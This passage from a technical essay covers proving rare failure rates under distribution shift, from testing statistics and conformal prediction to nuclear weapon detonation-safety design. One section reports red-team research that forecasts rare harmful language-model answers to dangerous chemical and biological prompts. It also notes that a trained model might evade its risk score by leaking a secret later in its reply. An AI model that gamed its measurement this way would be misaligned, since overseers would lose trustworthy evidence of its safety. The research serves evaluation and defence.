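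Subpopulations, named groups, and the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls only reweight the tested distribution, so they cannot cover a condition that never occurs in it. Suppose a camera fails in every snowy scene and nowhere else, and its tests include no snow. Its tested failure rate is zero, so its worst-case failure rate is also zero for any α or ρ.

Reweighting also can't give an input a right answer that it never had in the tests. If every picture of a cat in the tests is labeled "cat", no reweighting can swap the labels of cats and dogs. Reweighting can still represent some forms of concept shift, such as the pandemic's effect on what a fever indicates, if the old records include some viral cases.

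The total variation distance does allow new conditions, because at a distance of 0.01, any conditions can replace 1% of the mix. The system could fail in all of them, so the worst-case failure rate is at least 1%, however low the tested rate is.

The Wasserstein distance allows new inputs too, but takes account of how different they are from the old ones. It is the smallest average cost of turning one mix into another by changing inputs. The tester defines the cost of each change, for example as the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derived a limit on the average loss over every mix within a Wasserstein distance of ρ:

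worst-case loss ≤ γρ + average of φ + error term

φ(z₀) = the largest value, over all inputs z, of loss(z) − γ × cost(z₀ → z)

Here γ is the penalty per unit of cost. For each tested input z₀, a computer searches for the altered input z with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty, and φ(z₀) is that maximum. The loss on any altered input is therefore at most φ(z₀) plus γ times its cost. Averaging this bound over all inputs, with an average cost of at most ρ, gives the first two terms. The error term accounts for the finite amount of data.

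The limit is valid only if the search finds the true maximum. If the loss changes smoothly with the input and γ is high enough, the quantity being maximized has a single peak, and a simple uphill search will find it. A high γ suits small shifts, so Sinha and colleagues describe their guarantees as covering "small to moderate" robustness. Many networks use ReLUs, whose slope changes abruptly. For those networks, finding the worst change is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

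Sinha and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten digits, using a smooth network with at least 99% accuracy. Their calculated limit stayed above the worst-case loss they estimated from test data. But the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training examples, and they left the error term out of the comparison. They warn that the full bounds may be too large for practical use where security is critical.

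Rare failures are a difficulty here too. Suppose every small colour picture in a test lies 0.48 from its nearest error, the distance that Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula gave for an error rate of one in a million in noise. If the cost of moving a picture is the squared distance, moving it to its nearest error has a cost of about 0.23. An average cost of 0.01 is therefore enough to turn about 4% of the pictures into errors and leave the rest unchanged.

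Fog counts as a far larger change by this measure because it alters almost the whole picture. If it changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the measured change is about 31. A ball that allows for such fog in 1 picture in 100 must permit an average change of about 0.31. But that is also enough to move every picture in the test to its nearest error, so the worst-case failure rate is 100%. A tester could avoid this with a measure that treats fog as a small change and tiny crafted changes as large ones, but would then have to justify that measure.

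### Choosing the size of the shift

The formulas do not determine which α or ρ to use, and the coastal road shows how easily a buyer could choose a value that allows too small a shift. The road's mix is a subpopulation with a share of 0.5%, and it lies at a chi-square distance of about 20, a Kullback-Leibler distance of about 0.9 and a total variation distance of about 0.2. It therefore falls outside every row of the event inflation table, even though only the road's fog is unusual. Within a chi-square radius of 0.5, foggy dusk scenes could rise from 1 in 1,000 to at most about 1 in 31.

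A wider ball covers the road but gives a looser limit on the failure rate. When the ball's radius equals the road's chi-square distance, the camera's worst-case failure rate is about 6%, three times its actual rate of 2%. The ball also contains mixes in which the foggy scenes the camera misreads become more common but those it reads correctly do not. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such balls can lead developers to prepare for implausible conditions at the expense of likely ones.

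Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of distance and radius an important open question. They suggest, among other things, dividing the available data into deliberately dissimilar sets, for example by label or by loss, and choosing values that work well on all of them. A hospital group could treat each of its hospitals as a separate set. This approach uses past variation as a guide to future variation, so it would have been little help in anticipating the pandemic.

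People outside statistics find the share α easier to discuss, because they can compare it with the size of a group they want to protect. But a group's size in the tests does not limit how common it can become in use. To justify α, a buyer needs evidence that no relevant condition will be more than 1/α times as common in use as in the tests, and that evidence is hardest to get for rare conditions.

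Suppose a camera always fails when a certain kind of reflection appears, and the reflection appears in 1 in a million test scenes. On a new road, it appears in 1 in 5,000. The failure rate is 200 times as high, but the chi-square distance between the two distributions of scenes is only about 0.02 and the total variation distance is 0.0002. An engineer who compared a few thousand scenes from the new road with the test scenes could easily miss the difference.

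## What tests and deployment data can establish

All the worst-case limits above start from a tested failure rate, which the examples treated as known. In practice, a tester runs a number of trials, sees few or no failures, and must work out how high the rate could be. Data from the new conditions can replace some, but not all, of the assumptions about the shift.

### Trials without failures

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

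One failure raises the requirement from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million. A system that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of one in a million, has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 58 million.

The trials must also be independent. A road camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 3 million in 28 hours, but pictures of the same fog bank are not independent trials. The error rate per hour also depends on how many decisions the system makes in an hour. At ten decisions a second, a system that errs once in a million decisions makes a mistake every 28 hours on average. To err only once in a million hours, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 36 billion per decision, and showing that would take over 100 billion error-free trials.

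### Why testing alone falls short

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that the most critical software fails as rarely as required. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

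Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing much. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The last bug that keeps a program from meeting the required rate causes failures almost as rarely as that rate allows, so testers would wait for it almost as long as they would in a direct test.

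They found an exception when a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, which reduces the expected wait to 1.3 years. But systems that receive inputs this rarely usually take longer to process each one, and someone also has to check the answers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On one standard way of representing ignorance, the chance that it will survive another t hours is:

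t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99.9% chance of surviving one more hour but only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must already have seen it run for a billion hours without failing. An observer with a strong prior opinion can be more confident, but that confidence comes mostly from the opinion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must more or less believe in that figure before testing starts.

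Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could support such a belief. If a company's methods have produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next product a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of being sufficiently reliable. After ten successes, that still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it falls short. Running several independently written versions of a program helps less than one would hope, because an input that makes one version fail is more likely to be hard for the others, much as ImageNet-A was hard for networks that were not used to select its images. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining all this evidence supports stronger claims, but not strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

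Some engineers replied that probabilities are useless for design faults and that demanding them wastes money. Others accepted the arithmetic and used it to defend certifying software by good practice, without a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted neither position when they looked back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that when a probabilistic argument shows few grounds for confidence in a system, this is a benefit of the argument, because the lack of confidence is real. They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. How low a failure probability a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

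A classifier that takes a tenth of a second per picture can work through 3 million pictures in three and a half days, so a failure rate of one in a million per picture is within reach of direct testing, unlike Butler and Finelli's target. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that when simulation makes tests easy to run, the doubt moves to whatever decides if each answer is correct, and the same applies here. At ten seconds a picture, labelling 3 million pictures takes over 8,000 hours. If the labellers err once in 1,000 pictures, the results will include about 3,000 disagreements caused by bad labels, and a real failure can go unnoticed when a labeller makes the same mistake as the classifier.

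Reliability requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 10 million per demand. For a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the requirement was 1 in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

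### Forecasting from near-failures

The 3/n rule counts every success equally, including near-failures. With language models, a tester can often distinguish near-failures from other successes. These models choose words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one attempt may get a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts to larger numbers of prompts.

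Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompts are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, it falls to about 2.7 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for 1 in 100,000. The riskiest prompt in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 1 time in 60, even though a test of 1,000 prompts, each tried once, would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

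The method puts this pattern on a straight line. Each prompt with harm probability p gets the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and the tester fits a line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher still. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but only far enough out in the tail.

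Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts could be used to forecast the worst result in a much larger set. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because this takes much less compute than sampling thousands of replies. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. For four of Anthropic's 2024-era models, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

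The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Unlike the 3/n limit, it has no confidence level.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on prompts labeled "toxic" that people had sent to chatbots. The risk score used the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, selected for its large error, the true probability was about 60 times the forecast.

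Their explanation is that deployment may include rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. If 1 prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts, and the highest scores in deployment lie far above it. This can happen without any distribution shift. In the toxic-prompt tests, the researchers divided the same pool of prompts at random, and the forecast was still too low. Those results could be due to rare kinds of prompt, or to a tail that curves upwards instead of following a line.

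Distribution shift makes it harder to predict the highest scores in deployment from tests. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein distance and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough. Suppose a dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 100 million of the test mix and 1 in 100,000 of the deployment mix. The total variation distance is only about 0.00001, and the Kullback-Leibler distance is about 0.00006. But a million prompts from the deployment mix will contain about ten of the dangerous kind, while a million from the test mix will probably contain none. The model determines how much higher those ten score, and neither distance limits it.

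Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, using repeated splits of a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it about threefold. A model could in principle learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from one of the trained models and found no leaks, compared with 388 leaks from the original model. The training requires many scored prompts of the rare kinds, so it doesn't help with kinds of input that nobody has thought of.

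### Reweighting old tests

Under covariate shift, a tester who knows the likelihood ratios can use test results from one environment to estimate the failure rate in another. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that a program's reliability is specific to its environment and that nobody could make this conversion. Suppose the road camera's makers tested it on 3 million scenes, of which 3,000 showed fog at dusk, and it misread 300 of those. Such scenes are 200 times as common on the coastal road, so each of those failures gets a weight of 200. The estimated failure rate there is 300 × 200 / 3,000,000, or 1 in 50, and calculating it requires no labelled pictures from the coast.

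The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted cases now carry most of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size ≈ n / (1 + χ²)

Here χ² is the variance of the likelihood ratio over the tested distribution, which is twice the chi-square distance as Duchi and Namkoong define it. If a new site has only one kind of scene, and that kind made up a tenth of the tests, the ratio is 10 for those scenes and 0 for the rest. Then χ² is 9, and 3 million trials count as 300,000, which is exactly the number of relevant scenes tested. For the coastal road, χ² is about 40 and the effective sample size is about 74,000.

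Using that number in the 3/n rule can give too optimistic a result. Suppose an improved camera makes no mistakes in the same 3 million scenes. With an n of 74,000, the rule would limit the coastal failure rate to about 1 in 25,000. But only 3,000 of the scenes were foggy, so the failure rate in fog could be 1 in 1,000, and fog makes up a fifth of the coastal scenes. The safe limit is therefore about 1 in 5,000, which is the 3/n limit for all 3 million scenes multiplied by the largest likelihood ratio. The town could get the same limit from 15,000 labelled scenes of its own with no failures, without assuming anything about how the road differs from the tests.

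The likelihood ratios are themselves estimates. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) splits the error of a reweighted estimate into random noise and bias from wrong ratios. More trials reduce only the noise. If fog at dusk makes up 1 scene in 5 but the town's engineers believe it makes up 1 in 10, they will calculate a failure rate of about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 50, however many test scenes they have.

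This is easy to avoid for one named condition, because a thousand unlabelled pictures from the road would be enough to estimate the share of foggy dusk scenes at between about 17.5% and 22.5%. Estimating a ratio for every possible picture is harder, and researchers usually train a second model to do it. Enabe and Provasi did so and proved a limit on the weighted error. In one of their tests on real data, the limit held less often than guaranteed, and the shortfall grew with the change in the frequencies of the right answers. They concluded that the shortfall came from the failure of the assumption of pure covariate shift, not from an error in the mathematics.

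### Sets of answers, and refusals

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, say 99%, rather than an estimate of how often a single answer is wrong. The tester takes 999 labelled cases and scores each by how implausible the right answer is according to the model. The 990th-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the set for a new case contains every answer that scores no higher than this. If the new case comes from the same distribution, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so the right answer falls outside the set at most 1% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model gives large sets.

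Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift in 2019, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Certify or Refuse*. Their method, weighted conformal prediction, weights each labelled case by its likelihood ratio. It also includes the new case, weighted the same way, and treats it as having the worst possible score. The method requires that the ratios are correct and that the right answer for a given input doesn't change.

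A foggy dusk scene on the coastal road has a weight of 200, while the 999 labelled cases have a total weight of about 999. The scene therefore makes up about 17% of the combined weight. This exceeds the permitted 1%, so the set has to include both "clear" and "not clear", which doesn't help the driver. Getting its share below 1% takes about 20,000 labelled cases. A one-in-a-million guarantee takes about 200 million, compared with about a million without shift. The guarantee is also an average over all new cases, so errors may still be concentrated in one group.

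Conformal risk control extends the idea from missed answers to other kinds of loss. It picks a setting for a system, such as an alarm threshold, that keeps the average loss below a target. It usually relies on the loss falling steadily as the setting becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) derives a limit on the average loss for cases where it does not. With 100 settings to choose from and 100,000 labelled cases, that limit exceeds the target by 0.0056, which is small compared with a target of 10% but 5,600 times a target of one in a million.

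A system can also keep its error rate low by declining to answer. The insurer's software could pass every difficult claim to a person, but if it passed on nearly all claims, its few answers might be almost perfect but of little use. Liu and colleagues therefore studied how to guarantee both that the system will answer at least a stated share of cases in the new conditions and that at most a stated share of those answers will be wrong. Their procedure uses labelled cases from the old conditions and unlabelled cases from the new ones. It either certifies both guarantees at a chosen confidence level or certifies neither.

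What test data can certify depends on what the tester knows about the likelihood ratios. If the tester knows them exactly, enough data will show whether a system meets the required standard, unless it is exactly on the borderline. Halving the system's distance from the borderline roughly quadruples the number of labelled cases needed. If the tester knows only the largest value the ratios can take, no procedure can do as well for every possible shift, however much data it has. Liu and colleagues prove this for a guarantee that a system will answer half the cases and get at most half of those answers wrong. Certification becomes possible again if the tester can list in advance groups of cases that each have a constant ratio, such as "fog at dusk" and "everything else".

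In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified 583 with exact ratios but only 8 with estimated ratios. Neither version certified a guarantee that turned out to be false. A method that simply plugged in its estimates clearly violated the guarantee in 662 settings, and weighted conformal prediction, which isn't designed to provide this double guarantee, did so in 40. In a test on real data, the procedure did not certify a question-answering system when its questions changed from one collection to another based on news articles. A later check suggested that the system could not have met the target anyway.

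Eight certificates in 1,024 settings are too few to be of much use to a buyer who needs an answer, but that number fairly reflects how hard it is to give a guarantee when the ratios are estimated.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

All these methods assume that the right answers stay the same, and unlabelled data cannot test that assumption. For example, the insurer's software might correctly reject all claims for burst pipes, which make up a tenth of the total, until a court rules that the insurer must pay them. If the same kinds of claims keep arriving in the same proportions, the ruling raises the software's failure rate by ten percentage points, but any procedure that uses only the claims must give the same result as before.

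In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) developed learning methods that compare unlabelled inputs from the new conditions with the old ones, then accept or reject. The methods assume nothing about the mix of new inputs, but they must accept, with high probability, when the mix has not changed. They would therefore also accept after the court's ruling, which did not change the mix.

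The guarantee remains true because it includes a term for the errors that the best single model would make on the old and new data together. This term could be close to zero before the ruling but not afterwards, since one model cannot both reject and approve the same burst-pipe claims. The insurer could not tell from the claims that the term had grown. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that, without an assumption about the right answers, a limit on the error needs an extra term that cannot be identified from unlabelled data.

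The insurer could probably detect the change quickly by labeling a few recent claims. If it checks 29, it has a 95% chance of including at least one that the ruling affects. If a ruling affected only 1 claim in 10,000, the insurer would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance, by the 3/n rule.

### Drift monitoring and the wait for an alarm

Operators keep checking a deployed system because last month's labels can't guarantee how it will perform next month. A monitor that counts failures can't prevent the first ones, because they are its evidence. It can limit the delay before an alarm, and that limit is most useful when stated as the number of failures that will probably occur first.

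A fleet that makes a million decisions a day with a failure rate of one in a million has one failure a day on average. The operator could sound an alarm at seven failures in one day, or at 47 in a 30-day month. If failures are independent, each rule gives a false alarm about once in 33 years. The table shows how many failures occur before the alarm when the failure rate rises at the start of a day or month.

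| Alarm rule | Rate rises tenfold | Rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 failures in a day | Usually 7, within a day | About 440, over seven months |
| 47 failures in a month | 47, in about five days | Usually 47, in about three and a half weeks |

The daily count detects large changes quickly but rarely detects small ones. An operator can run both rules together, but this produces twice as many false alarms. Raising either threshold would reduce false alarms but leave more failures undetected.

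These figures assume that the operator learns of every failure immediately. If staff check only 1 decision in 100, the same fleet will have failed about 100 times for each failure they find. A lender may not learn for a year that a borrower has defaulted, and by then the model will have made another year of decisions. The operator also needs time to act. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after the surge in requests.

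If an operator recalculates an ordinary 95% limit every day and relies on it the first time it looks good enough, the operator will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance for the limit to look good by luck. Enabe and Provasi give a version that holds simultaneously at every sample size above a minimum, so the operator can check it as often as necessary. It is only slightly looser than a limit meant to be checked once, but it still assumes covariate shift.

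Monitoring the inputs can reveal a shift sooner than waiting for errors, since a monitor that counts foggy scenes may detect a change in the weather before the camera has misread anything. But someone must have chosen to count fog, and a general comparison of images could easily miss something as rare as the reflection that the camera always misreads. A monitor that counted those reflections would detect them, but each one it counted would already be a failure, so its alarm would come too late if a single failure could kill many people.

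## Nuclear weapon safety targets that assume an accident has happened

Since the 1950s, American weapon designers have had to prevent even one accidental nuclear explosion. Their bombs spent years in storage and on aircraft, and some of those aircraft crashed or caught fire. The crashes were not chosen to defeat the bombs' safety devices, but nobody had tested the devices in a representative sample of crashes. In 1968 the Pentagon nevertheless set a numerical limit on the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident, and engineers still work to essentially the same limit.

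### From yearly targets to the Walske criteria

With early bombs, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the material inside, and safety then depended on switches that kept electrical power away from the firing circuits. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how close these switches came to failing in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber carrying two bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only a low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives. On other flights, crews had unknowingly carried weapons with the same type of switch in the wrong position because of shorted wires or human error.

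An early Defense Department study of acceptable risk assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Sandia was the laboratory responsible for the safety of the complete weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the rule in a 1957 Sandia report was that expected deaths from an accidental explosion should be no higher than the number of Americans who die in natural disasters each year.

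A yearly limit of this kind is hard to turn into a requirement for a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disasters kill 500 people a year and an explosion would kill 100,000. The rule permits a 1 in 200 chance of an explosion each year. If the weapons have one accident a year, each accident can have a 1 in 200 chance of causing an explosion, but if they have ten, the chance per accident can be only about 1 in 2,000. A designer could meet the target either by improving the bomb or by assuming fewer accidents.

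By the late 1960s, according to Weaver, some agencies calculated the probability of an explosion given that an accident had occurred, while others included the probability of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that passed military requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits now known as the Walske criteria in a letter of 14 March 1968. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes them. The criteria apply to premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctioning components, before the weapon receives the "prearm" signal that must precede arming and firing.

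| Conditions | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Normal environments: expected storage, handling and operation, in which the weapon should stay fully reliable | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments: conditions such as fire, a crash or lightning, in which the weapon need not stay fully reliable | 1 in a million per exposure or accident |

An environment is abnormal if engineers no longer expect the weapon to work in it, though they still expect it to be safe. This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because a bomb that can no longer detonate after a fire satisfies it. Walske also required that if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation be below one in a million.

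### What the condition removes and what it leaves out

The accident limit is a conditional target that restricts the probability of a detonation given that an accident has happened, so a designer doesn't need to know how often accidents happen. The United States recorded 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, or about one a year. If each had carried exactly the permitted risk, the country could have expected about one accidental detonation every million years. With ten times as many accidents, it could have expected about one every 100,000 years, even though every weapon still met its target.

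Someone else therefore has to limit the number of accidents. In January 1968, weeks before Walske's letter, a B-52 with four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. The next day, the United States ended the flights that had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. Ending them made accidents rarer without making any bomb safer in a fire.

Like the guarantees for named groups, a conditional target can fail if conditions within the group change, and "accidents" is a very broad group. Sandia's engineers avoid this problem by applying the limit to each credible accident separately, so any mix of credible accidents also meets it. Someone still has to decide which accidents are credible.

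The US Department of Defense (DoD, 1996) applies the numerical criteria only to component malfunctions. It requires "positive measures" to prevent deliberate unauthorised arming or launch, but sets no probability for either. DoD's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) provides for a separate analysis of unauthorised launch, which may be qualitative and aims to make such a launch as unlikely as possible.

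This division makes sense under the response test, because a fire does not burn hotter when a bomb is vulnerable to heat, whereas a saboteur who learned of the vulnerability might start a fire. Elise Rowan reports in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015) that the US National Academies advised against relying on probabilistic risk assessment to improve security at nuclear weapon sites, because the probability of an attack is so hard to quantify. Rowan also notes that the official lists of environments cover physical conditions such as fire and vibration, but not necessarily the human mistakes that lead to them. The Walske criteria also do not cover a launch that a president orders because of a false warning.

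### Why accident records could not prove the number

Around the time of Walske's letter, Sandia set up a group to examine the safety of existing weapons. The group concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to support a useful estimate. By the 3/n rule, even if all 32 accidents had been independent and representative trials, the absence of a nuclear detonation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per accident was below about 1 in 11. Some of the 32 could not have led to a nuclear detonation because the nuclear material was not in the bomb.

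Donnell (2011) writes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that it is "impossible to test-in safety", because realistic accident tests destroy the hardware, cost too much and sometimes need facilities that do not exist. Donnell adds that no number of tests would be enough, given the uncertainty about which accidents can happen. In December 1964, a bomber with five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. According to Wolfgang, the designers had not anticipated that one accident could expose a weapon to both extreme cold and intense heat. In 1996, DoD acknowledged that nobody had yet extensively tested credible combinations of abnormal environments.

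The Sandia group instead studied how individual parts behave when they burn, melt or break. The experiments showed that circuit boards melted and made new connections, that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. These results contradicted earlier engineers' assumptions, such as that heat would open soldered joints and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. The group displayed the damaged parts in a "burned board room" for Sandia's managers and visiting officials.

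These experiments showed which parts nobody should rely on in an accident, though they did not yield a failure rate. Within two years the group had a new approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which relies on a few parts whose behaviour engineers can predict and treats everything else as unpredictable. Replacing the old designs took much longer, and in 1990 only half the weapons in the stockpile had the new features.

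### Strong links and weak links

The approach uses isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and relies on independence to meet the numerical safety targets. Isolation means keeping energy away from the parts that could start a detonation. A metal barrier encloses those parts, but it needs an opening so that the weapon can work when the president orders its use. A tough mechanical switch called a strong link blocks the opening.

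Incompatibility means the strong link opens only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Older switches opened when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, which a loose wire could supply. A strong link needs a specific sequence of pulses to open, called the "unique signal", and locks in the safe position if it receives the wrong sequence.

No switch or barrier survives every fire, so the weapon also contains a weak link, a part it needs in order to detonate. Heat permanently disables the weak link well before the strong links fail, which leaves the weapon inoperable.

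Wolfgang works through a transport accident in which a power line falls on a weapon. The crash has wrecked an ordinary safety switch, so electricity reaches the two strong links, each of which has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting it through. The weak link is undamaged, so the weapon could still detonate, and only the strong links prevent it.

Suppose that fuel from the vehicle catches fire. As the strong links heat up, their failure rate rises to some unknown level. But the weak link fails first, and after that electricity can reach the firing circuits without causing a detonation. Wolfgang compares this "thermal race" to one between an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock. The engineers only need to know that the weak link will always fail first, which they can establish from physical properties such as melting points, without knowing the probability of each kind of fire. The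 margin between the weak and strong links has to be wide, because a fire could heat the strong links first.

The signal needed a similar argument, because damaged equipment can send pulses of its own. Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, describe a sequence of 24 events, each of type A or type B. If both types were equally likely and each event were independent of the others, an accident would produce the right sequence about once in 17 million attempts. But a fault may favour one type. Suppose the sequence consists of 23 As followed by one B, and a damaged circuit produces an A 23 times out of 24. The chance of the right sequence is then:

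(23/24)^23 × (1/24) ≈ 0.016

That is about 1 in 64. Mueller and colleagues therefore judge a sequence by the accident most likely to produce it, which makes this a worst-case guarantee over distributions. With 12 As and 12 Bs, the worst independent source produces both equally often, so no independent source has more than about a 1 in 17 million chance of producing the sequence.

Real faults can also depend on what has just happened. A live wire that swings between two contacts could produce A, B, A, B indefinitely and would almost certainly match an alternating sequence. The sequence must therefore contain each pair of neighbouring events (AA, AB, BA and BB) about equally often. Other rules forbid more than four identical events in a row and exclude regular or symmetrical sequences. Mueller and colleagues concede that the length of 24 events also reflects engineering judgement. This length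 leaves room for an undiscovered weakness to make a match 100 to 1,000 times more likely.

Unlike a password, the unique signal's sequence is usually unclassified, because the signal protects against accidents, and secrecy would not make a fire less likely to generate the sequence. A person who knows the sequence and has access to the right equipment could send it, so other measures have to protect against people.

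The design also allows the cables and computers that carry the signal to behave unpredictably in an accident, as long as they pass on one event at a time and contain no stored copy of the sequence. Only the device that sends the signal and the strong link that receives it must respond predictably.

### Multiplying two failure rates

An engineer could in principle build one strong link with a failure rate of one in a million. Wolfgang considers such a device almost impossible to verify, because the tests would need far more parts than the weapons themselves. Designers therefore use two strong links, each with a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and multiply:

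1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

By the 3/n rule, this cuts the number of failure-free trials needed from about 3 million to about 3,000 for each link. Even 3,000 destructive tests in each type of accident would be a lot, so the figure for a single link rests partly on physics, computer models and judgement.

The multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently. Weaver warns that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. At Goldsboro, one accident disabled three of the four safety mechanisms. If each mechanism had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a crash, multiplication would give a 1 in a million chance of all three failing, but the three failures had the same cause.

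In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model of this problem for software. They imagined several teams writing programs for the same task without consulting each other. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey of such methods, calls independent failure the one essential assumption behind their use. Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs can fail together even if the teams work entirely separately, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a newly written program will fail on it. For two programs:

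P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the result of multiplying the programs' average failure rates. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and it can be far larger than the squared mean when failures are rare. Suppose each program fails half the time on 0.2% of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails 1 time in 1,000. Both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 1 input in 2,000, or 500 times the one in a million that multiplication gives. A majority vote among three programs would not help, because at least two would fail on half of the hard inputs, making the vote wrong 1 time in 1,000, as often as a single program.

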